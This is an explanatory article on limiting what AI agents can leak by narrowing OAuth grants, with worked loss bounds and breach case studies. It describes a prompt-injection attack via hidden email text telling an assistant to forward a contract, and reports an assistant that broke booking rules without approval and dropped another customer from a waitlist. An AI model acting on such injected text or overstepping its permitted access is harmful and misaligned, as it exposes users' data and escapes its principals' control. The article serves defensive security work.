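# Limiting what AI agents can leak by narrowing the access they are given when connected

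## How an agent is connected to data and how the data gets out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail service, a file store, a code repository or a database. To do useful work for someone, it needs access to that person's data, and it can leak any data it can reach. An attacker may steer the agent with hidden instructions, someone may steal the credentials that give access to the data, or the agent may make a mistake. Security engineers call it exfiltration when data ends up with someone who should not have it.

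An agent gets access to a service through a connection, which a user or an administrator approves. All the permissions behind one connection make up its grant. Keeping the grant small is an old way to limit leaks, but people who build and secure agents disagree about how to do it and how much it helps. Some would fix narrow access when the user connects the agent. Others would grant access task by task, forbid certain combinations of permissions, or allow broad access and check the agent as it works. The mechanics are the same in each case, and a common example illustrates them, in which an employee links ChatGPT to a work mailbox in Microsoft Outlook.

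### Connecting an assistant to a work mailbox

Agents are usually connected to data through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give one company's software limited access to data held by another, without handing over a password. The company that holds the data divides access to its service into named permissions, called scopes. Examples in Microsoft's documentation include separate scopes for reading a user's calendar, writing to it and sending mail as the user.

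When the employee chooses the Outlook app, ChatGPT opens Microsoft's sign-in page in the browser and sends a list of the scopes it is requesting. OpenAI's help page *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists fourteen for the mail app. Mail.Read allows reading messages, Mail.ReadWrite allows changing them and Mail.Send allows sending them. Versions of these that end in ".Shared" allow the same actions in mailboxes that other people have shared with the employee. Other scopes cover contacts, mailbox settings and the basic profiles of everyone in the company directory.

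Microsoft then shows a consent screen listing the permissions and the app's publisher. An administrator has to consent to many of the more powerful permissions on the organisation's behalf. According to OpenAI, the administrator's screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator has to accept the whole list or cancel. To shorten the list, the administrator has to change ChatGPT's settings beforehand. Some permissions there are optional, but the rest stay selected until the administrator disables every action that depends on them.

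One of the fourteen scopes, offline_access, concerns how long access lasts rather than mail. It appears on the consent screen as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", and Microsoft treats it as granted whenever a user grants any other permission of this kind.

Once the employee accepts, Microsoft sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a one-time code, which ChatGPT exchanges for tokens, credentials that stand in for the user's approval. The access token lets ChatGPT into the mailbox and lasts about an hour. The refresh token, which Microsoft says is typically valid for 90 days, obtains new access tokens without the employee doing anything more. It therefore gives ChatGPT standing access, which remains valid between tasks until someone revokes it. If an employee connects the mailbox to summarise one long thread and then forgets about it, the assistant still has access to the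 mailbox for months.

The agent's vendor has to store these tokens. Anthropic, whose assistant Claude connects to outside services in much the same way, keeps them encrypted in what it calls a token vault. Claude's software retrieves them automatically when a user makes a request, and Anthropic deletes them when the user disconnects the service. Extensions that run on the user's own computer store their credentials there instead. A token in the vault carries only the permissions the user granted, though these may exceed what the connection needs. If a service does not specify which scopes it requires, Claude requests those published by the service's authorization server, and Anthropic acknowledges that this list may be too broad.

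Days later the employee asks what the finance team sent yesterday. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and the search terms, and the software around the model attaches the access token and sends the request to Microsoft's Outlook service. The service checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, then returns the matching messages. The model reads their text before it decides on its next step. Every later request carries a token and is checked in the same way, but the check does not show why the model made the request.

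The AI vendor provides a second layer of control. Approving a Microsoft permission does not by itself enable the matching action in ChatGPT, so an administrator can consent to Mail.Send and still leave sending disabled. Claude has a similar layer for Gmail. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks the user to approve each message before it sends, replies or forwards, and the owner of a company account can decide whether members may turn off these approval requests. Microsoft or Google enforces the scopes, but only the AI vendor enforces the action settings and approvals.

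### Access for one user and access for an organisation

The employee's connection uses delegated permissions, so the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user and cannot open anything that the user could not. With application permissions, the software acts under its own identity, without a signed-in user, and can access all the data that the permission covers. Microsoft illustrates the difference with Files.Read.All, a permission that exists in both forms. The delegated form gives access to the files that one user can read, while the application form gives access to every file in the organisation. Users can consent to many delegated permissions for their own data, but application permissions generally need an administrator's consent.

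Likewise, a delegated Mail.Read permission gives access to the employee's mailbox, while the application version gives access to everyone's by default. In *Lost in Permissions*, a study of the apps that plug into Microsoft 365, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) single out application permissions as particularly sensitive because they can give persistent, organisation-wide access.

However, delegated access is only as narrow as the user's own access. When a finance director connects an assistant to email, the assistant gets access to the director's mailbox. If years of file sharing have left an employee with access to folders the job no longer requires, an agent with a broad delegated permission over files can open them too.

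Some arrangements fall between the two. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag, a product in public beta that puts Claude into a team's chat channels, connects to Google with its own credential rather than that of the person asking. An administrator can sign in with a Google account that has access to the relevant content, or use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person and can be given access across the whole organisation. In both cases, the account's permissions determine how much Claude can access, regardless of who is asking.

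### Where an MCP server sits

Many agents reach their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom integration that each new data source used to need. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

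A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers a service's functions to an agent as tools. For a mailbox, these might be "search messages" and "send message". The assistant's application, called the host, runs a separate client for each server, and the client passes requests and answers between the host and that server. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, so that a server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This separation applies only to the servers, and the model may still read what all of them return.

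The MCP server therefore sits between the assistant and Outlook, and each of the two connections uses its own token. The client obtains the first token through the OAuth steps described above and can request more scopes later under the protocol's rules. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client includes this token in every web request to the MCP server. The server then calls Outlook with a second token, issued by Microsoft. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to pass the first token on to Outlook.

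Narrowing the assistant's token for the MCP server does not narrow the server's token for Microsoft. Suppose the assistant's token permits only reading, while the server's permits reading and sending. Only the server's code then prevents the assistant from sending mail, and anyone who steals the server's token can both read and send. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine typically takes its credentials from that machine's settings, without an OAuth exchange between client and server. The permissions that matter for what can leak from the mailbox are the ones Microsoft checks when it receives the server's request.

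### Three ways for data to get out

The first way is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a stranger sends the employee a message with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to find the latest supplier contract and forward it to an outside address. The employee doesn't notice the line, but an assistant that retrieves the message as plain text receives it. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant fetches the mail using Mail.Read, and the instruction becomes part of the model's input. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant makes one request to search for the contract and another to send it out under Mail.Send. Both requests carry a valid token and stay within the approved scopes.

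The stranger needed only the employee's address. A mailbox is an unusual tool to connect to an agent because anyone can put text into it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the inbox as its example of a tool that is both something to protect and a source of hostile instructions. The review also cites experiments in which injected text changed whether an application called outside services or disclosed data.

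A thief who copies a stored token from the vendor's systems, the MCP server's logs or the user's computer can bypass the model and send requests straight to the mail service. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that these requests "appear legitimate to resource servers". A stolen access token works until it expires, which for Outlook means about an hour. A stolen refresh token can work for much longer, although some services also require a secret that belongs to the app itself. For apps that cannot keep such a secret, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token regularly. Such thefts have already happened at companies that held tokens for many customers.

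Agents also leak data without an attacker. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to send a salary table to Anna in personnel, and it picks the Anna who works for a supplier. Or it might reply to everyone on a thread and quote an earlier message that half of them had never seen. OpenAI advises users to confirm the mailbox and the recipients before they approve a message, and to check Outlook before repeating an action that stopped partway, because the action may have taken effect despite an error message.

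All three cases depend on the same grant. Without Mail.Send, the assistant cannot forward the contract by mail or send the salary table to the wrong Anna, and the thief cannot use the token to write to colleagues in the employee's name. Without the ".Shared" scopes, the shared mailboxes are out of reach in every case. The vendor's own controls protect against less. A request for approval may stop an injected instruction or a mistaken address if the user reads it carefully. Neither that request nor a ChatGPT setting that disables sending stops a thief who sends requests directly to Microsoft. The scopes and the token's expiry date still limit the thief, and someone may notice and revoke the access.

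### Least privilege

Narrow grants apply the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They claimed that its main benefit was to limit the damage from "an accident or error". They also saw that if few programs hold a privilege, there are few to examine when someone suspects misuse. They did not regard any of the eight principles as an absolute rule, but considered a violation a sign of possible trouble that deserves a careful look.

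The rule is hard to apply to an agent because it is unclear what counts as "the job". A payroll program has one job, and an engineer can work out in advance which files it needs. An assistant connected to a mailbox may summarise a thread on Monday, clear out newsletters on Tuesday and write to a customer on Wednesday. Monday's task requires only permission to read a single thread, but the connection as a whole requires permission to read, change and send, because the employee will eventually ask for each. Much of the disagreement over how to limit agents is about whether the rule should apply to the single task or to the whole connection.

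Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished most protection systems, which only decide whether to release information to a program, from more demanding ones that would keep some control over the information after its release. Someone who gives income figures to a tax adviser, for example, may want to prevent the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They described computer systems that could do this as rare and incomplete. OAuth scopes only control the initial release. Mail.Read determines whether an agent may read a message but places no condition on where the text goes next. If the agent has another way to send text out, such as a second connection or a web request, withholding Mail.Send will not stop it.

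### The confused deputy

Prompt injection has a precursor in a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by Norm Hardy, who worked there, recounts it with inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

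The customer had no right to touch that file, and the compiler contained no bug in the ordinary sense. Hardy noted that its code was correct when written and became wrong only when the engineers added the permission. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It used its own authority to write statistics and was supposed to use the customer's to write debugging output, but it could not indicate which authority a given request relied on. A deputy here is a program that acts for someone else, and it is confused when it uses its own authority to carry out another party's wishes.

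An agent that reads an employee's mail with the employee's authority closely fits the description of a confused deputy. The employee has allowed it to search and send mail. The stranger who wrote the hidden line has no access to the mailbox except to send a message to it. When the agent acts on that line, it uses the employee's authority to do what the stranger wants, and the mail service receives what looks like an ordinary request from an approved app. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy and a way around authorization, not only as a weakness of the model.

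Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the customer had none for the billing records, the compiler could not have written there on the customer's behalf. This works because the compiler's code keeps the customer's file separate from its own. That separation is harder with a language model, because the employee's request and the stranger's line reach it as text in the same context, and it may not reliably distinguish which one an action serves.

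A narrower permission would have helped at Tymshare, up to a point. The compiler needed to write one file but had permission to write to a whole directory. Had the engineers limited it to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But the customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it, and Hardy reminds readers seeking a solution without capabilities that this file needs protection too. Least privilege reduces the loss from a confused deputy but does not prevent the confusion.

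### Direct and indirect reach

Security practitioners call the damage that a compromised connection could do its "blast radius". This can be divided into two parts. The first, the direct reach of a grant, is all the data and operations that the grant itself opens to whoever holds it. For the employee's mailbox, that includes the messages, contacts, shared mailboxes and directory profiles, and the power to send mail in the employee's name.

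The indirect reach is what someone can open next with the passwords, keys and login links found within the direct reach. Mailboxes contain many of these, such as the password a colleague sent for a supplier's ordering system or the database key an engineer pasted into a thread about an outage. Many websites also let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Someone with only the Mail.Read permission can find the passwords and keys already in the mailbox, and can also request a reset link, read it when it arrives and take over the account.

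Saltzer and Schroeder described a related problem, which was determining whether a user named O'Hara could in any way gain access to a certain file. Checking O'Hara's permissions for the file is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change those permissions, or change who is allowed to change them, and so on. Within a single system, an administrator can in principle follow that chain to its end. With a mailbox, the chain runs through other companies' systems, and its length depends on what people have written to each other over the years. The consent screen lists the scopes, from which a careful administrator can work out the direct reach, but it does not show the indirect reach.

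## The case that access granted at connection sets the most that can be lost

If the mailbox assistant's grant doesn't include Mail.Send, its token can't be used to send mail, even if the assistant makes a mistake, follows a hidden instruction or has its token stolen. Supporters of narrowing access at connection therefore argue that the approval sets the most an organisation could lose through the agent, and that later safeguards only affect how much of that it does lose.

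### A limit that does not depend on the model

Many defences against prompt injection only make it less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter catches 99% of hidden instructions and that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 200 messages then has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past the filter (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), and email costs almost nothing to send. But if the agent lacks permission for an action, the action is refused however many messages the attacker sends.

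*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes language models as "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. The NCSC therefore advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. It also wants them to put more effort into safeguards outside the model that limit its actions, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from it.

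The same limit applies to every kind of leak, so an organisation that narrows an agent's access does not have to predict which kind will happen.

A limit on access works even if no one notices the leak. This matters most for stolen tokens, which are hard to spot in use. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) examines a year of thefts from online business software using methods commonly associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters. Investigators often could not tell the thieves' activity from normal use, because the thieves worked through apps the victims had approved and set off no unusual sign-in alerts.

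Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) gives the same advice to companies that build agents. It warns against relying on prompts, or on assurances that an agent will only do a certain thing, in place of "hard authorization boundaries". It recommends limiting each agent by resource (which site or workspace), by data (which collection or sensitivity label) and by operation (reading, writing or exporting). It also describes how an agent's access can grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, adds more write access than the job needs, and rarely looks at the role again.

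The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. The guidance, written jointly by six government agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

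However, both documents indicate that access decisions also matter after connection. The fictional company's mistakes include checking permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Microsoft and the agencies also recommend temporary privileges for high-impact actions, which is closer to granting access task by task. Both documents therefore give clearer support to the premise that permissions cap the loss than to the conclusion that a careful approval at the start is enough.

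### The bound and a worked example

The argument can be written as a bound. Let a grant G consist of the scopes s₁ to sₙ, and let R(s) be the set of data and operations that scope s opens. The direct reach of the grant is the union of these sets:

D(G) = R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₙ)

An agent can reach anything that at least one of its scopes allows, so removing a scope reduces its access only if the remaining scopes don't allow all the same things. For example, Mail.ReadWrite also allows reading, so an administrator who removes Mail.Read but keeps Mail.ReadWrite has not reduced the agent's access.

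To find the indirect reach, start with the direct reach and look for every password, key and login link in it, including links that someone could request and then read there. Add whatever these open, search the newly opened systems for more credentials, and repeat until nothing new turns up. Call everything this process adds I(G). If V is the cost of the worst use that anyone could make of a set of data and operations, the loss L satisfies:

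L ≤ V(D(G) ∪ I(G))

V has to include harm done to other people and harm done through them. For instance, an agent that can send mail as an employee could persuade a colleague to pay a false invoice.

Access granted at connection limits what can be lost only if the service enforces its scopes correctly and an attacker cannot obtain a wider grant. Microsoft describes a campaign, which began in mid-2025, in which the second condition failed. Callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve an app that the attackers controlled, in some cases one disguised as a legitimate Salesforce data tool. Because the attackers chose the app, the modest permissions requested by a legitimate vendor's app offered no protection. Only a limit on what employees could approve, or on what their own accounts could open, would have reduced the most that could be lost.

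The invented figures below apply the bound to the mailbox assistant. The full grant lets it read, change and send mail, including in shared mailboxes. The narrow grant only lets it read the employee's own messages. For simplicity, the values are added together.

| What someone could reach | Full grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's own messages | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Messages in shared mailboxes | $60,000 | – |
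| Contacts, settings and directory profiles | $5,000 | – |
| Changing and deleting messages | $10,000 | – |
| Sending mail as the employee | $35,000 | – |
| **Direct reach** | **$150,000** | **$40,000** |
| Supplier's ordering system, through a password in the employee's mailbox | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Accounts that accept a login or reset link sent to the employee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Customer database, through a key in a shared mailbox | $250,000 | – |
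| **Indirect reach** | **$400,000** | **$150,000** |
| **Largest possible loss** | **$550,000** | **$190,000** |

The narrow grant cuts the largest possible loss by about two-thirds. Most of the saving comes from restricting access to the shared mailbox, because one thread there contains a database key. If the administrator had removed only the permission to send, which may look like the most dangerous one on the list, the largest possible loss would have fallen by just $35,000, to $515,000.

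Almost four-fifths of the possible loss that remains under the narrow grant is indirect. The company could reduce that part without changing the grant, by deleting the stored password and key and by requiring more than an emailed link to get into an account. With these changes, the maximum loss under the full grant would be $150,000, which is less than under the narrow grant alone. Combining them with the narrow grant would reduce the maximum to $40,000.

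In practice nobody knows these values, but removing scopes cannot enlarge the direct reach, and a smaller direct reach cannot contain more credentials. An administrator can therefore be confident that removing an unneeded permission will not raise the bound, whatever the mailbox is worth, as long as nobody makes up for the missing permission in some other way.

### A vendor with thousands of tokens

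Suppose a vendor stores 5,000 customer tokens, each for a mailbox like the one above. The most that could be lost across all of them is $2.75 billion under the full grant and $950 million under the narrow one. That total would be somewhat lower if customers shared suppliers or databases, because a system that several tokens open counts only once.

Keeping the tokens together also changes the pattern of losses. Suppose each of the 5,000 customers has an independent 1% chance per year of losing its token. About 50 would lose theirs in a typical year, and the number would almost never exceed 80. If the vendor instead has a 1% chance per year of losing all 5,000 tokens at once, the average annual loss is the same, at most $27.5 million under the full grant. But most years would have no losses, and a single theft would expose every customer on the same day. The vendor's risk is probably higher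 than a single customer's, since a thief has far more reason to attack a store of 5,000 tokens than any one customer. The six agencies similarly warn that agent systems attract attackers by gathering user data, company data and keys in one place.

A customer can do little about the vendor's security after handing over a token, but it can limit what the token can access. If only one of the vendor's 5,000 customers chooses the narrow grant, the most that customer can lose falls by two-thirds, but the total that could be lost through the vendor barely changes. To lower that total, the vendor has to request fewer permissions from every customer.

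Thieves have stolen from stores of this kind several times since August 2025. The victims' reports make it possible to compare what a token gave access to with what the thief took.

### Salesloft Drift and Klue

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales records and support correspondence, and to other services such as Google mailboxes. An intruder spent months in Salesloft's systems before using any of these connections. According to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*, the security firm Mandiant found that the intruder was in the company's code repositories between March and June 2025 and later took customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

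From 8 to 18 August the thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Google told a news site it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the thefts, describes queries for customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. The thief then searched the exported data for credentials that could open other systems, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google's investigators concluded that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the thefts.

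One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline. The thief first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and listed every type of record there. Over the next few days the thief counted accounts, contacts and users and studied how Cloudflare handled support cases. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft three days later. For the eight days before the cut-off, the token's permissions were almost the only limit on how much of Cloudflare's Salesforce data the thief could reach.

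The loss was smaller than those permissions allowed. Cloudflare (2025) found that the thief took case subjects, correspondence and contact details, but no attachments and no other kinds of record. Customers had pasted secrets into some of the correspondence, where Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use a customer's Cloudflare account). Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens and replaced them all.

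How much of the correspondence a narrower grant would have protected depends on what the chat agent needed. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. If the agent only had to create a case for each new enquiry, permission to create cases without reading old ones would have protected all the old correspondence. If it also looked up a visitor's earlier cases, it needed to read some of that text, and a narrower grant could have protected only the rest. Neither grant would have stopped the theft of the token. Cloudflare's advice after the incident included checking that every outside application has the minimum access it needs, and not giving vendors administrator accounts.

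The mailboxes connected to Drift are a clearer test of whether access granted at connection limits the loss. On 9 August the thief used stolen tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The thief could open only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisations. A credential covering a whole organisation would have let the thief read every mailbox in it.

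The software company Elastic had one such mailbox. Elastic (2025) reported that the thief may have had read-only access to it and that its Salesforce data was unaffected. Read-only access would have stopped the thief from sending mail in an employee's name. But Elastic found a small number of incoming emails containing credentials that might still have worked, and had to warn the affected customers.

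Something very similar happened in June 2026 at Klue, whose AI platform supplies sales teams with information about competitors. Klue had 500 customers, according to Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack*. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that ran Klue's integrations, and the code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Encrypting stored tokens offers little protection against this, because the service has to decrypt them to use them. The tokens covered many services, including Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that the theft had affected them.

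Klue disabled the affected systems the day after the intrusion, a much faster response than at Drift, but the thief had already copied data in bulk. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales messages. A tool that only displays notes about competitors inside Salesforce has no obvious need to read price quotes, and without that permission the quotes would have been safe. However, a tool that analyses why a company won or lost its deals might need them. As with Drift, the value of narrowing access depends on how much of it served the product's purpose. It would take surveys of many connections to show how often agents have more access than they need.

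### Context.ai, Vercel and Composio

The known losses at Drift and Klue were mostly data that the stolen tokens gave direct access to. Two incidents in spring 2026 went beyond that.

In June 2025 the company Context.ai launched an office suite in which AI agents built documents, presentations and spreadsheets and could also act in users' other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account, although Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's Google settings appear to have allowed the grant.

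In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems, hired investigators and shut the product down. It did not work out until April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens and had used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker went on from there to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and moved through internal systems to customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack, because the theft passed from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers, who had no say in the employee's choice.

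The exact scopes behind "Allow All" are not public, according to SlashID's *Vercel April 2026 security incident* (2026). SlashID, a security vendor, infers that the suite needed access to at least Google's document, spreadsheet, presentation and file storage services, and cites reporting that it could also read Gmail. Access limited to a few chosen documents would have kept the attacker out of the mailbox and the rest of the employee's files. That might have stopped the attack at its first step, but this is uncertain because Vercel has not explained how the attacker turned a token into control of the whole account. Narrower access would not have protected the chosen documents or any password written in them.

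At the last step of the attack, a restriction unrelated to the original grant reduced how much that grant indirectly exposed. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later, and the attacker decrypted only variables without that mark.

Composio provides ready-made connections between AI agents and other applications, and stores the tokens for developers who build on its platform. In May 2026 an intruder got into an internal agent that monitored Composio's systems and reported failing connections. The intruder used the agent to take control of the automated systems that repair those connections, and eventually ran code in the environment where customers' tools execute. The intruder reached the token store through Composio's own agent, and tighter limits on what that agent could trigger might have stopped the intrusion earlier.

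Composio (2026) listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and one to five for each of about two dozen other services. It put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had roughly 1.7 million. It has not said what the intruder did with most of the leaked tokens or which permissions they carried. Limiting each GitHub connection to one repository instead of all of a user's repositories would have reduced what each token exposed, but not the number of tokens leaked.

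The number of tokens taken is a poor guide to the damage. One of the GitHub tokens belonged to Composio itself and gave access to its production code. In response, the company disguised parts of that code to make it harder for the intruder to find weaknesses, and took its dashboard offline while it did so. The intruder also obtained several Composio employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into other internal systems. Those systems accepted magic links, which are emailed links that sign in whoever opens them, so the intruder could request a link and open it from the employee's mailbox.

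This required only read access to the mailbox, so withholding permission to send or delete mail would have made no difference. Excluding messages with login links from the access granted would have closed this route.

The clean-up also showed why a token's permissions still matter after someone discovers a theft. Composio could not revoke every token itself, though it put the exceptions at under 5% of connections. Google, for example, refuses revocation requests for apps that an administrator has approved for a whole organisation, so the administrator has to remove the app. Deleting a connection in Composio does not necessarily invalidate the token at the connected service either. Until the customer acts, the thief can use everything the unrevoked tokens allow.

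### How reading mail opens other systems

Composio's experience shows the main difficulty with treating the access granted at connection as a limit on what can be lost. Permission to read a user's mail can give access to any account that accepts an emailed link, even though it looks like one of the milder permissions on a consent screen because it doesn't let an app change or send anything.

Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* treats the Vercel and Composio incidents as the same attack. It argues that both began with a stolen OAuth token, whereas older attacks began with a phishing email to steal a password. By its account, the token gave the attacker access to the mailbox, and password resets, magic links and stored credentials then gave access to other systems. Composio's own report confirms the magic links. The mailbox's role in the Vercel incident is the author's interpretation,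 and the author works for a company that sells protection against this kind of attack, including a tool that hides reset links until the user passes a further check.

The indirect reach also changes after the connection, because the grant fixes which kinds of data an agent can open, but new data keeps arriving for as long as the access lasts. Suppose the employee in the worked example approves the narrow grant in January, with a ceiling of $190,000. In March a colleague emails the employee a password for the payroll system, worth another $300,000 to a thief. The ceiling is now $490,000, even though nobody has changed a permission or seen a new consent screen.

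A thief can also extend their reach by learning from data that contains no credentials, which the formula captures only through V. Composio worried that the intruder would find weaknesses by reading its code, and Cloudflare suspected that the thief would use the stolen information to target customers of the affected organisations. Such uses cause harm, but no one can list them in advance by searching a mailbox for passwords.

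Supporters of narrow grants can accept all this and still argue that the grant sets the most that can be lost. If reading mail opens so much, administrators should treat it as one of the most powerful permissions they can give and withhold it from an agent that only schedules meetings. The case for withholding an unneeded permission is stronger when nobody can say how far it leads. An agent that does need to read mail is harder to limit, because the most it can leak stays high whatever else the administrator removes. The most effective remedies for that agent are outside the grant. Composio recommends turning off magic links for secondary systems, and Vercel advises customers to require a second proof of identity at login. Either step reduces what any agent or thief can reach through a mailbox.

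### Credentials that nobody granted

Removing a permission lowers the maximum loss only if users don't restore the access another way, which they often do. An employee whose assistant cannot open a shared mailbox may forward the messages to a mailbox the assistant can open, paste a personal access key into the chat, or connect a second tool with wider permissions. In the worked example, connecting a second tool with the full grant brings the maximum loss back to $550,000, and a second vendor then holds a token too.

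An agent that runs on an employee's computer may also be able to read configuration files that contain keys, or use a browser that is already signed in to the company's systems. If a tool refuses a request, the model may look for another way to finish the task and come across one of these, even when no attacker is involved. The Help Net Security article describes the same risk in a mailbox, where an agent might find credentials in a thread and use them because they help with its task.

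Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a news report of related behaviour in Australia. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant changed the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Getting around a booking rule is not the same as using someone else's password, but it suggests that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task. An agent that does so could well use a key that is available to it.

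The bound therefore has to start from every credential the agent can reach, not only the grant. If K is everything those other credentials open, the search for further passwords and keys starts from D(G) ∪ K. Suppose the assistant has the narrow grant but runs on a laptop where an engineer has saved the key to the $250,000 database in a settings file. The largest possible loss is then $440,000 instead of $190,000.

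## The case for granting access task by task

The employee connects the mailbox to the assistant before knowing what to ask of it, so an administrator can safely remove only the permissions that no future task will need. Supporters of task-scoped access want each task to get permissions for only the actions and items it needs, and want those permissions to expire when the task ends. They argue that most permissions in a fixed grant are unneeded at any given moment, and that an attacker who hijacks the agent can use all of them.

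In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for granting company agents access task by task. These agents typically receive every tool their role might need when they are first configured.

The mailbox assistant's three tasks from earlier show how large the surplus is:

| Task | What the task needs | Scope it uses | What else that scope allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: summarise a thread | Reading 12 messages | Mail.Read | Reading every other message |
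| Tuesday: clear out newsletters | Deleting mail from six senders | Mail.ReadWrite | Changing or deleting any message |
| Wednesday: write to a customer | Sending one message to one address | Mail.Send | Sending any text to anyone |

On Monday the assistant doesn't need Mail.ReadWrite or Mail.Send, and the stranger's hidden line relies on Mail.Send. On Wednesday the assistant needs Mail.Send to send one message to one customer, but the scope allows far more than that.

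In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finer scopes cannot close this gap, because a scope covers a kind of action when a task requires only a specific one. If a bank offered a permission to transfer up to $500, an agent told to pay Bob $100 could still pay him $499, or pay someone else.

The access also lasts much longer than the work. Suppose the assistant works for ten minutes on each of the 64 or so working days in the 90-day life of a refresh token. It uses its access for about 11 of those 2,160 hours, or 0.5% of the time, but anyone who steals the token could use it at any time.

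Surapani and colleagues therefore want each tool call to be approved or refused when the agent makes it, instead of the agent being trusted broadly from the start. In their view, a valid credential is not enough, and the action must also fall within what the user delegated.

### How MCP clients ask for more access

The Model Context Protocol has offered a modest form of task-by-task access since November 2025, when a revision introduced incremental consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the current rules, which date from July 2026, a client can start with few scopes and request others as it needs them.

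Suppose a mail server defines the scopes mail:read, mail:change and mail:send. The assistant's client sends its first request without a token, and the server returns status code 401 with the required scope, mail:read. The client opens the authorization page, the employee approves reading, and the client receives a token for that scope alone.

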